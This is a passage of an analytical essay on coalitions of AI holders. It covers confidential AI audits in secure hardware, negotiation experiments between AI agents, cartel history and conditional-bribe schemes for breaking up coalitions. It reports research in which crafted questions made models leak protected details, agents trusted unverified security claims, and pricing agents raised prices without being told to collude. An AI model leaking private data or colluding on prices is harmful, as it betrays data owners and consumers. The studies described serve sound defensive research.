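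A coalition could divide its rules in the same way. If a member's payment does not arrive, a smart contract can take the deposit at once. If a member sold data to a firm that later resold it to the dominant actor, the sale can be attested, but someone has to judge whether the member knew where the data would go. Chandra and colleagues advise letting as much as possible rest on attested facts. That makes enforcement quick, but it also tempts members to satisfy only the letter of the rule. For example, it is easy to check whether a member has provided the 10,000 server hours it promised, but that check doesn't show whether the results are any good.

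When evidence is ambiguous, the response should stop short of a verdict. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps: asking for clarification, investigating the specific point, demanding more intrusive checks, asking for a temporary pause, and finally imposing a partial penalty.

### A confidential audit, step by step

Suppose the coalition wants to know whether a member has sold computing power to the dominant actor. The member's sales records would answer the question, but they would also reveal its customers and prices to its rivals. An audit by an AI system inside sealed hardware could work as follows.

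1. The member and the coalition agree on the exact questions, such as "Did any sale in October go to a buyer on this list?", and on the permitted answers: yes, no, or unclear.
2. The member confirms that the sealed machine is running the auditing program both sides approved. It then encrypts its records so that only that program can read them.
3. The AI auditor reads the records, asks for documents that seem to be missing, and looks for signs of tampering.
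4. The machine releases the answers and a note on how complete the records seemed, and nothing else. It signs them, which ties the answers to that program, those questions and those records.
5. The machine deletes the records and its working notes.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype of this for safety tests of AI models. The developer does not want to reveal its model, and the auditor does not want to reveal its test questions, since the developer could prepare for them. Each encrypts its secret and uploads it to the sealed machine, which runs the test and publishes the score in a public log. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that earned the score. The prototype ran a small model for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the gap arose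 because the sealed machine had no graphics chip.

The idea of using a model as the trusted go-between comes from *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a capable model can replace a trusted third party if it keeps no memory between tasks and its inputs and outputs are strictly limited.

The limits on output are essential because a sealed machine can still leak secrets through its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside secure hardware and asked them questions about private documents. When an attacker crafted the questions, the undefended models revealed protected details in 59 to 100 per cent of attempts. The researchers reduced this to between 1 and 3 per cent by training the models to resist and having another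 model check every answer and rewrite any that leaked details. They also padded every answer to the same length, because response time can indicate how much a model has to report.

If each hostile question has a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak after 100 questions is 63 per cent. Limiting the auditor to yes-or-no answers helps a great deal, but twenty such answers can still identify one possibility among a million. A member would therefore want a cap on the number of questions as well as a say in their wording. The coalition might prefer to keep some questions secret, because a member that sees them all in advance can adjust its records to match.

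Secrecy does not help if the records are false or incomplete. The auditor can compare a member's sales ledger with its bank statements and its customers' purchase records, so a member that lies has to falsify several documents consistently. The auditor would still miss a sale that none of these documents recorded.

### Secure hardware, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a walled-off part of a processor with encrypted memory. It is designed so that neither the machine's owner nor the cloud company hosting it can read or change what happens inside. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell such chips, and the large cloud companies rent them out. In benchmarks cited by Duddu and He, running a model this way added less than 7 per cent overhead. But attackers have inferred secrets from timing and memory traffic, and in 2025 academic teams showed that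 someone with physical access to a server could extract its signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A coalition member should therefore never host the machine that audits it.

Attestation lets an outsider check what program a sealed machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it together with a random number the outsider has just sent. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. The random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old signature. In Duddu and He's document tests, these signatures added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the running time, plus about a minute at the start to fingerprint the model. One signature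 can serve a whole coalition, because the chip can combine the members' fingerprints in pairs until a single one remains. In a group of a hundred, each member needs at most seven other fingerprints to confirm that the signed one includes its own. Attestation requires trust in the manufacturer, and anyone who steals a chip's key can forge its signatures.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no trusted chip. A member could publish a sealed fingerprint of its contribution log, then prove that the entries add up to at least 1 unit without showing any of them. Some blockchains already confirm payments this way while hiding the amounts. Checking a proof is quick, but producing one takes far more work than the original calculation. For AI models, Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own.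 Related techniques, which compute on encrypted data, take about five minutes per token for a model of 7 billion parameters, according to figures that Duddu and He cite. At that speed, a 500-token audit report would take almost two days. The proof also covers only the log that the member sealed, so a member could seal a false log and still produce a valid proof.

Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit sums, and secure hardware suits documents that someone has to read. Users of secure hardware have to trust its maker as well as its design, and the audit prototype ran on Amazon's own technology. If the dominant actor makes the chips or runs the cloud, coalition members would have to trust their opponent. Schnabl and colleagues note that the parties could repeat an audit on several makers' hardware and choose which result to believe, but then a single compromised machine would expose the records.

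*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and splits the secret among several providers, so that no small group of them can read it. The paper studies inventors, who must describe an idea to sell it but may lose it by doing so. In its scheme, AI agents for the inventor and the investor negotiate inside secure hardware, which deletes everything if they reach no deal. A provider has little reason to steal the idea if the expected penalty exceeds its share of the idea's value. Suppose a breach by any one provider has a one-in-five chance of being detected. With a single provider, the secret is safe only if it is worth less than a quarter of the penalty. If three must collude, they have to split the value and any of them may expose the others, so the secret can be worth up to 2.9 times the penalty that each faces.

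### Will AI delegates trust a sealed machine?

Secure hardware does little for a coalition if the members' delegates misjudge it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent replying to a potential buyer, and had another model score how much each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when agents were told they were not in secure hardware and 0.45 when they were told they were. An attestation confirming the claim raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the ten models disclosed less after seeing it. A failed attestation cut the average to 0.09, and every model disclosed less.

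The experiment used simulated attestations, so it tested how agents react to evidence, not whether the hardware works. The agents believed an unsupported claim almost as readily as a verified one, which a fake auditor could exploit. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, AI players of the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under these confidentiality rules than when they could not. Holders would do better to decide for themselves what to put into an audit than to rely on a delegate's judgment of whether it is safe.

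### What is ready in late 2026

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Coarse monitoring of electricity use and cloud companies' billing and usage records are ready now. Programs can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity when the operator cooperates, but nobody has tested them systematically against an operator trying to disguise its work. Meters built into the chips need 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to become widespread. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

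Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of their six "layers" of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round these until research advances considerably. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, and could provide some assurance with little preparation. A coalition of firms has no intelligence agency, so it would have only the first two of these. The six layers also cover only operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would leave out many smaller holders.

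For now, a coalition could automatically check payments and cloud usage and answer simple questions about documents, as long as most members cooperate. Checking anything more would require giving people access, as Anthropic did when it let METR's staff inside.

### One alarm in two

Obadia expects AI agents to negotiate agreements and verify them cheaply. The checks may cost little to run, but each mistake can set off a dispute. Suppose the coalition checks all 100 members every month, and each check wrongly accuses an honest member 1 per cent of the time. If everybody is honest, about one member a month is falsely accused. If one member cheats and the check catches 90 per cent of cheats, the coalition can expect 0.9 true alarms and 0.99 false ones a month. Slightly more than half of the accused are then innocent, so a real cheat can plausibly claim to be one of them.

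Measured error rates for AI systems that check contracts are hard to find. A Stanford team reported in 2024 that leading AI tools for legal research gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 per cent of test questions. Newer models may well do better, and open legal questions are harder than checking an invoice against a list. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy for programs that recognise AI training in cooperative settings, and found no published false-alarm rates for methods based on power use. If 95 per cent accuracy meant catching 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly accusing 5 per cent of honest members, five of every six alarms in the example would be false.

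A second check on each alarm greatly reduces false accusations if its errors are independent of the first check's. With two checks of the original quality, the coalition would catch 81 per cent of cheats and accuse an honest member about once in eight years. If both checks use the same AI model and the same records, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add little. Human reviewers could do the second check instead, but they would have about two alarms a month to examine in a coalition of 100 members and at least 100 a month in a coalition of 10,000.

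### When cheating does not pay

A deposit deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds what cheating saves. False alarms weaken this deterrent because honest members sometimes pay the penalty too. The condition then becomes (r − f) × penalty > gain, where r is the chance of catching a cheat and f is the chance of punishing an honest member. With r at 0.9 and f at 0.01, the penalty for a breach that saves 1 has to be about 1.12, only slightly more than the 1.11 needed without false alarms. False alarms mainly harm honest members. If members lost a deposit of 1.25 whenever a monthly check raised an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would give an honest member an 11 per cent chance of losing it within a year, an expected loss of 0.14. At a rate of 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.57, more than a quarter of the 2 units that the member hopes to gain.

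Weak checks can still deter cheating if the coalition repeats them. A monthly check with a one-in-five chance of catching a cheat has a 93 per cent chance, over twelve months, of catching a member that cheats all year. But repetition helps only when each check has an independent chance of catching the cheating. A member that hides its sales in a subsidiary the auditor never sees will pass every check.

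Checks also have to detect violations in time. Suppose the coalition checks at the end of each month, gives the accused two weeks to respond and allows a month for an appeal. A member that stops contributing at the start of a month keeps its deposit for about two and a half months. A coalition of 65 that needs 60 contributors fails as soon as six stop in the same month, long before the first appeal ends, and six forfeited deposits will not revive it. A member may also expect the dominant actor to have won by then, in which case expulsion is no threat, but losing money already in escrow still is.

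In a fast contest, a coalition could act provisionally on an alarm and decide later whether the accused member is guilty. Chandra and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents, a pause followed by a review instead of an instant shutdown. The coalition could freeze the accused member's deposit, have a reserve member contribute in its place, and release the deposit if the accusation fails. A wrongly accused member would lose some interest and suffer some embarrassment, but that is easier to repair than a forfeited deposit.

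### Openness helps the enemy too

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare, even though arming is expensive for everyone, because monitoring is hard to get right. It must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state, and often no level of openness does both. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's fear of inspectors had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection teams to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

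A holder's records are dangerous in the same way, because they show which members rent servers from the dominant actor, which are short of cash, and which could not survive a price war. Suppose a member that opens a share s of its records has a chance s of being caught if it cheats, and loses 3s units in security. With a deposit of 1.25, s has to exceed 0.8 to deter cheating. The loss is then at least 2.4, more than the 2 units that membership brings, so nobody joins. With a deposit of 2, s could fall to just over 0.5 and the loss to about 1.5. Members that can afford larger deposits can therefore open less of their records.

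Confidential auditing reduces the trade-off because the auditor can read everything while the other members see only its answer. If the sealed machine leaked a twentieth of what full openness would, the member in the example would lose 0.15 by opening all its records to the auditor. This largely solves the problem for promises that a member can prove from its own records, as long as the members trust the hardware.

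Automated checking is much less useful for promises of refusal. To find a hidden data centre or an unrecorded sale, the coalition has to look beyond the records a member hands over and interview its staff, inspect its sites or reward informers. These methods reveal much more than whether the member complied. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the risk of attack, and suggest that deterrence can protect parties that disclose such information. A small AI holder has no comparable means of deterring a dominant actor.

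An audit's result can also be sensitive. A failed audit shows everyone which member is wavering, and a passed one can prove to whoever bribed a member that it behaved as agreed. The auditor is also an obvious target for tampering.

### How cartels fall apart

Cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, have dealt with the same temptations for more than a century. Each member would gain by secretly selling a little more at a slightly lower price. Economic theorists long considered such cheating the main weakness of cartels, but Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's 2006 review found that it only occasionally ended them. Cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within one and others survived for decades. The greater dangers were new competitors and the need to revise the agreement when conditions changed. Price wars that looked like punishment for cheating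 were often disputes over how to share the market.

One reason cheating rarely ends cartels may be that they work hard to prevent it. The more sophisticated cartels monitored their members in several ways, and some groups that couldn't may never have formed a cartel. So the record doesn't show that a coalition could do without checks, but it suggests that once checks are adequate, a good procedure for renegotiating will help more than further spending on checks.

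In a later study of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up without intervention by the authorities. This may be because failing cartels have more cheating to punish, but a coalition whose alarms are wrong half the time still has reason to be cautious about retaliating. Cartels with an agreed way to compensate members when demand shifted tended to last longer. A coalition of AI holders would need such a scheme even more, because its opponent can change market conditions deliberately, for example by cutting prices in the one line of business a few members depend on.

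## Whether the stronger side gains more from AI negotiation

The dominant actor can use all of these tools too, by sending AI delegates to its own talks, collecting binding promises from its partners and auditing its suppliers. The fifth premise, that it gains less than the coalition, depends on what counts as a gain.

A holder gains in absolute terms if the tools leave it better off than before, and in relative terms if they improve its position compared with the dominant actor's. A shopper who saves money has little reason to care that the shop saved more, but in a contest the difference can decide who wins. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states turn down deals that would benefit them when they fear a partner will gain more and later use the difference against them.

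Suppose each of a hundred holders can contribute 1 to a coalition that has to match three fifths of the dominant actor's strength, which is 100. The coalition needs sixty contributors. If new tools then make every contribution 10 per cent more effective and the dominant actor 20 per cent stronger, the coalition has to reach 72 with contributions of 1.1, which takes 66 contributors. Both sides have gained in absolute terms, but the coalition needs six more members. It could keep up by recruiting more until the dominant actor had grown by about 83 per cent, beyond which even all hundred holders would not be enough.

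### Who saves more when talks become cheap

The main argument that AI negotiation would help the coalition more than the dominant actor is that the dominant actor already decides as one, so cheaper talks save it little. If each conversation costs 0.05 units, the dominant actor spends 5 units speaking to all 100 holders, while the holders spend about 2.5 each settling terms with one another in pairs. If conversations become almost free, the holders together save about fifty times as much as their opponent. Forethought, which advocates AI tools for coordination, likewise expects that groups facing unusual barriers to coordination today could benefit disproportionately.

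The saving is this uneven only if the dominant actor acts as a single unit. Departments of a large company compete for budgets and hide problems from each other. Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market, so cheaper internal coordination could let the largest firms grow further. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *Agentic Inequality* that large firms may use more agents to automate their internal processes, on a scale that smaller competitors cannot easily match.

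Cheaper negotiation also lets the dominant actor bargain with people it used to ignore. A company that can't afford to haggle with each small customer offers them all the same terms, which protects those who bargain badly. With AI agents, it can haggle with everyone, using a better model than most of them have. The weaker side may therefore save more on negotiation but lose more in each deal.

### What a better model wins

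Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this loss in trades of people's own belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then traded on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

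Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged goods under its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. Participants did not know during the experiment that the models differed.

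In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. In an analysis of all 782 sales in the four markets, sellers with Opus got an estimated $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid an estimated $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

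People who got worse terms did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another. Seventeen preferred their Opus deals and eleven preferred their Haiku deals, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices.

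Haiku users were content with their trades even though they got worse terms than Opus users. A coalition therefore can't rely on its members to complain when the dominant actor's agents out-negotiate them, and would have to compare the terms they receive. The experiment is weaker evidence of what the dominant actor could do with its money, because everyone had the same $100. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered to trade household goods, and Anthropic, which sells both models, describes the project as a pilot.

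*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models haggling over 50 real products, such as cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, and the buyer's budget varied. A separate test compared six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions won bigger discounts as buyers and conceded smaller ones as sellers.

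They then took 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer earned 9.5 per cent less on average than a strong seller, and the weakest earned 14 per cent less. Weak buyers overpaid by only 1 to 2 per cent. The seller's model generally mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points.

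The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller for buyers with the largest budgets than for those with the smallest. This is partly because a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a low price. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept any price within their budget, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the listed price. More money does not by itself give an actor more bargaining strength, though a rich actor would probably correct such carelessness.

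Several of those models were already old in 2025. Liang and Xu tested newer ones and found that capability differences between models from one company shifted the division of the surplus by about 17 percentage points. Capability predicted the division less well when the models came from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to two rival flagships. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. The dominant actor therefore cannot be sure of winning by choosing the model with the best general test scores. But it has the resources to test every model in each role before choosing one, and it can use the results in all its deals.

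### The side that holds the resource

In all these experiments both parties had something to trade. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler contest, in which one agent, the keeper, has $100 and another, the asker, asks for it. The keeper may give some away if that seems reasonable but should keep as much as possible. The asker is raising money for a cause and may not threaten or deceive.

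Fifteen agents played 1,049 games, and each met every other in both roles, once keeping the money and once asking for it. The keeper's identity explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the asker's explained 2 per cent. Five unusual agents account for part of the gap. Three almost never gave anything away, and two, which the researchers had trained to persuade, gave money away easily. Without those five, the keeper's identity explained 22 per cent and the asker's 4 per cent. Askers wrote quite different messages for one named person than for a group, but they raised practically the same amounts.

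The keepers that lost least usually refused the first request. Keepers whose first gift exceeded $50 went on to give away everything in 95 per cent of games. Training could remove or instil the habit of refusing. When Sadab and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 persuasive conversations, in which the persuader hardly ever had to refuse anything, the share it gave away as a keeper rose from 12 to 84 per cent. They also trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 842 replies from two keepers that never lost, and its losses fell from 95 to 1 per cent. A better-trained asker took 99 per cent from the small model before this training but only 2 per cent after it.

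If the dominant actor wants the holders' data, business or signatures, the holders are the keepers. These results suggest that a cheap delegate trained to refuse could protect them from a much more persuasive opponent. The evidence is still thin, because the small trained keeper faced only two askers, both versions of the same small model. No one has shown that it would resist the best persuader available.

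Data holders who want the dominant actor to lower its prices or show restraint are the askers, and a more eloquent delegate may gain them little. They need something the dominant actor wants. It would hardly miss one holder's data, but sixty holders acting together may control enough data for their refusal to matter to it. A coalition can therefore put its members in the keeper's position, which mattered far more in this game than skill at asking.

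The game also makes refusal look better than it would be in a real negotiation. One side's gain was the other's loss, so a keeper lost nothing by always refusing. In the coalition's own talks, a delegate that refused every opening offer would lose its share of a surplus of 240. The asker also had nothing to offer in return, whereas a dominant actor can make side deals with individual members. Sadab and colleagues expect the keeper to matter less when the asker can supply evidence or make enforceable commitments.

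### How much could the dominant actor take?

Suppose a contributor pays 1 towards a success worth 3. If its share of the negotiating cost is 2.5, it ends up 0.5 worse off than with no coalition. If tools cut that share to 0.1, it gains 1.9. The dominant actor could then take back up to 1.9, for instance by bargaining the final settlement down from 3 to 1.1, without leaving the contributor worse off than with no coalition.

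The table applies the shifts measured in the experiments to this settlement, assuming that the dominant actor would gain the same fraction of the 3 units from its advantage.

| Advantage of the dominant actor | Share of the 3 units lost | Contributor's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.90 |
| More capable model (Liang and Xu) | 17% | 1.39 |
| More patient agent (Liang and Xu) | 40% | 0.70 |
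| Both, if they add up | 57% | 0.19 |
| Coalition's agent trained only to persuade (Sadab and colleagues) | 84% | −0.62 |

Nobody has tested agents in a settlement of this kind, so the figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a capability gap alone would not cancel the benefit of low-cost negotiation, but that choosing the wrong negotiator could. Pooling helps because a coalition that bargains as one needs only one good negotiator, instead of one for each holder.

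The coalition could fail even if each holder's loss to the dominant actor were well below 1.9. Under an assurance contract, if the holders expect the dominant actor to take x from each of them, a holder signs only if its chance of being pivotal, given that at least 59 others sign, is above 1/(3 − x). This threshold rises from one third when x is 0 to one half when x is 1, so fewer holders would be willing to sign, even though each contributor would still gain 0.9.

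Only losses caused by the coalition reduce the 1.9. If the dominant actor's agents would take an extra 0.5 from every holder's ordinary contracts with or without a coalition, holders that stay out lose it too, and contributing is still worth 1.9 more than having no coalition. Better AI could therefore make the holders poorer without changing their reason to organise.

### Can the weaker side catch up?

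Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and results caused by unequal access to AI agents. They describe gaps in whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. These gaps compound because a party with many good agents can rehearse a negotiation thousands of times against a model of its opponent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that people may also be shut out because they lack the skills to use agents or because agents work less well in their language.

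The dominant actor also has an advantage of scale. Suppose a better negotiating agent costs 20 units to develop and wins an extra 0.3 in each deal. The dominant actor can use it against all hundred holders and gain 30, but no single holder would pay 20 to protect 0.3. Together, the holders could develop an equally good agent for 0.2 each, less than the 0.3 each stands to lose. The agent is easier to fund than the contest itself because the group can withhold it from anyone who does not pay, and assurance contracts work best for goods that can be withheld.

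Falling prices are the usual reason for optimism. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. But a negotiator's success, unlike a phone's usefulness, depends partly on how good the opponent is. A reader who commented on his essay at Cosmos Institute, which published it, expected a world of contracts for everything to favour those with better agents, and suggested that agents could differ much more than people do. Sharp and colleagues note that companies charge more for stronger reasoning and faster responses, but that extra quality may bring diminishing returns on many tasks, so a cheap agent could become good enough. That is plausible for a routine purchase but less likely in a long contest in which each side adapts to the other.

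Krier proposes that governments or philanthropists supply basic agents to those who cannot afford them, much as public defenders represent people who cannot pay for a lawyer, and also suggests vouchers and credits for computing time. Even a modest subsidy could prevent the worst mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the middle group of models accepted loss-making contracts in only 0.6 per cent of negotiations, far less often than the weakest group. A subsidised agent of middling quality would therefore secure most of the absolute gain, but the gap with the stronger side would remain. The subsidy would also have to come from a sponsor outside the dominant actor's control, which rules out the state if the state is the opponent.

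Another remedy is to match agents with others of similar ability. This could work among coalition members, who have reason to want a fair process, but the dominant actor has no reason to give up its better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses matching alongside basic services and describes an easy solution as unlikely. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce one existing inequality, the power of online platforms over their users.

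A fixed protocol, which limits what negotiators can say or propose, would leave less room for skill. Liang and Xu tried a mild version in which agents could exchange only numbers. Agreement fell slightly, from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the differences between companies' models persisted because the models also made different offers. To remove the advantage of skill, a protocol has to restrict the offers too. If a mediator asks every holder for 1 unit and allows only yes or no, a skilled delegate can do no better than a simple one. Such a protocol suits the coalition's internal talks when everyone's gain is known to exceed the cost.

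Any protocol for talks between the coalition and the dominant actor would need the dominant actor's agreement, but the coalition can restrict its own negotiator without it. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator who is unable to concede can be stronger than one who is free to. The members could instruct their negotiator to reject any settlement worth less than 2 to each of them, and require a vote of all members to change that. No argument could then persuade the negotiator to accept less. But if the dominant actor would never offer more than 1.5, the coalition would lose a deal that would still have left each contributor 0.4 ahead after its costs.

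### Cartels and plotters

Forethought warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and a few people plan a coup, and that AI companies could use them to collude against everyone else. It also says the wealthy may benefit first by default, because some of the tools need a lot of computing power.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software and found that, where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

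Lower negotiation costs would not help a cartel much, because five firms have only ten pairs and can settle terms for 0.5 units at 0.05 per conversation. The firms lack a court to enforce their agreement and a safe way to inspect each other's books. Smart-contract escrow could enforce the agreement, and confidential audits could make inspection safe. Tools that make promises binding and checkable may therefore help a few colluding firms more than tools that reduce negotiation costs, while a coalition of a hundred needs both kinds. If the colluding firms are the largest AI developers, the tools could even create the dominant actor that the holders would then have to restrain.

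Forethought proposes developing what it calls defence-favoured versions of these tools, which means choosing designs that are hard to misuse and spreading them widely. It considers open tools for group discussion fairly safe. It says the same of tools for finding weaknesses in an institution's rules if they are widely available, but if only a few people had them, they could help someone exploit those weaknesses. It worries most about confidential tools, because complete privacy shelters colluders and too little exposes people to surveillance. It argues that careful developers should start early because someone will build these tools anyway, but it has seen no convincing analysis of which designs are best. The argument gives developers a reason to try to influence the designs, but it does not show that any particular design helps defenders more than attackers.

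A coalition that is boycotting or suing the dominant actor can act openly once enough holders have signed, but a cartel or a coup plot has to stay hidden for much longer. A custodian like the one in Cashman's scheme, which publishes the names together with the statement they signed, would therefore protect a coalition but be nearly useless to a cartel. Plotters could run their own software without the publication rule, but they would have to find each other and come to trust the software without the custodian's help.

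## Conditional bribes and threats by the dominant actor

The dominant actor can avoid having to out-negotiate a coalition by persuading enough members to leave. To do this, it can use the same kind of promise that brought them together, a binding one whose terms depend on what others do. An assurance contract makes it safe to join whatever the other holders decide, and a conditional bribe can make it safe to leave whatever they decide.

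Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that an outsider can control a committee's decision at almost no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from the rest. In an example from Dal Bó's 2004 draft, three neighbours own a green area together, and a developer wants to buy it on terms that would harm all three. The sale needs two votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the harm if that vote proves decisive. A neighbour whose vote isn't decisive cannot change the outcome and gains a penny by voting yes, while one whose vote is decisive is fully compensated and also gains the penny. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies. Discussing the offer beforehand does not help the neighbours unless they can make a binding agreement, because each still does better by voting yes.

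*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a related scheme, which Andrew Miller devised against systems that pay people to vote on whether a statement is true. Everyone who votes with the majority earns P. An attacker promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the true answer wins. Voting falsely then earns a voter slightly more than P instead of P if the true answer wins, and P instead of nothing if the false answer wins. If everyone votes falsely for this reason, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing.

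Commenters on DanielVarga's *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015) found a gap in the argument. In a version with 99 voters where a successful attack costs everyone something, a voter who knows that the others are split 49 to 49 does better by resisting, because siding with the attacker would make the attack succeed and the attacker would then owe no bribe. Buterin replied that large groups of confused and fallible people cannot maintain such an exact balance, which was also his main reason for doubting assurance contracts. Dal Bó's bribe avoids this problem because it pays most when the other votes are evenly split.

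### The offer to sixty members

Suppose exactly sixty of the hundred holders have signed but not yet contributed. If any of them leaves, the agreement lapses and those who stayed lose nothing. The dominant actor promises each member 2.01 units for leaving if the other 59 all stay, so that its exit alone breaks the coalition, and 0.01 if any of them also leaves.

| Others who stay | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
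|---|---|---|
| all 59 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 58 or fewer | 0 | 0.01 |

Leaving is better in both rows. If all sixty leave, none of them is pivotal, because the coalition would have failed even if any one of them had stayed. The dominant actor therefore pays only sixty token sums, 0.6 units in total, to prevent a surplus of 240.

The dominant actor could spend even less, 0.02 in total, by approaching only two members. Each would leave for the same reason, and neither would be pivotal. With exactly sixty members, though, the dominant actor hardly needs this trick, since it could simply pay one member 2.01 to leave.

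The condition matters more when the coalition has spare members. If it has 65, six must leave for it to fail, and buying six outright costs slightly more than 12 because each might turn out to be pivotal. Under the conditional offer, the dominant actor approaches seven members and pays 0.07 in total. All seven leave, and the 58 who remain would be too few even if any one of the seven had returned.

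### Will the members believe the offer?

The scheme needs a promise that members believe, enough money for the worst case, and proof of who left. The worst case is when just enough members leave to break the coalition, because each of them was then pivotal. With 65 members, that means paying 2.01 units to each of six members, so the dominant actor must show it has about 12 units even though it expects to spend 0.07.

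Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its word. He suggests that a big corporation dealing with one legislature after another would do so to protect its reputation. This reason is weaker for a state that nobody can sue and that expects it will soon not need anyone's goodwill. But such a state can deposit 12 units in a smart contract or with an escrow agent the members trust. Members could therefore believe its offer of a bribe even if they would never believe its promise of restraint.

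Escrow guarantees only that the bribe is paid. Once the coalition has collapsed, the dominant actor can recover the money by raising its prices, so a member that accepts 2.01 to leave should be sure that the coalition's success was worth no more than 3 to it.

AI delegates remove one practical obstacle to conditional bribes. Dal Bó thought that complicated offers might provoke more argument than simple ones and be hard to communicate quickly and safely. Sixty delegates can read sixty private contracts in seconds, and a delegate told to maximise its holder's payoff would accept. DanielVarga replied to the original puzzle that players who know they reason alike should see through the offer and refuse it together. This works best among copies of the same software, and delegates that run on one model come close to that. But in Tewolde and colleagues' games, the newer models defected almost every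 time unless something made promises binding, which gives little reason to expect delegates to refuse together.

### Deposits, spare members and counter-offers

The most direct defence is a deposit that members forfeit if they leave. If the dominant actor makes its offer to all sixty members, a deposit of 1 each raises the total bribe from 0.6 to at least 60, because the actor has to cover every leaver's loss. But it can instead approach only two members and pay each slightly more than 1. The dominant actor has to compensate one more member than the number of exits it needs, so a deposit protects the coalition much better if there are also many spare members, which raise that number.

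| Members | Exits needed | Cost of buying them outright, no deposit | Cost of the conditional offer, no deposit | Cost of the conditional offer, deposit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 65 | 6 | 12 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 80 | 21 | 42 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 100 | 41 | 82 | 0.42 | 42 |

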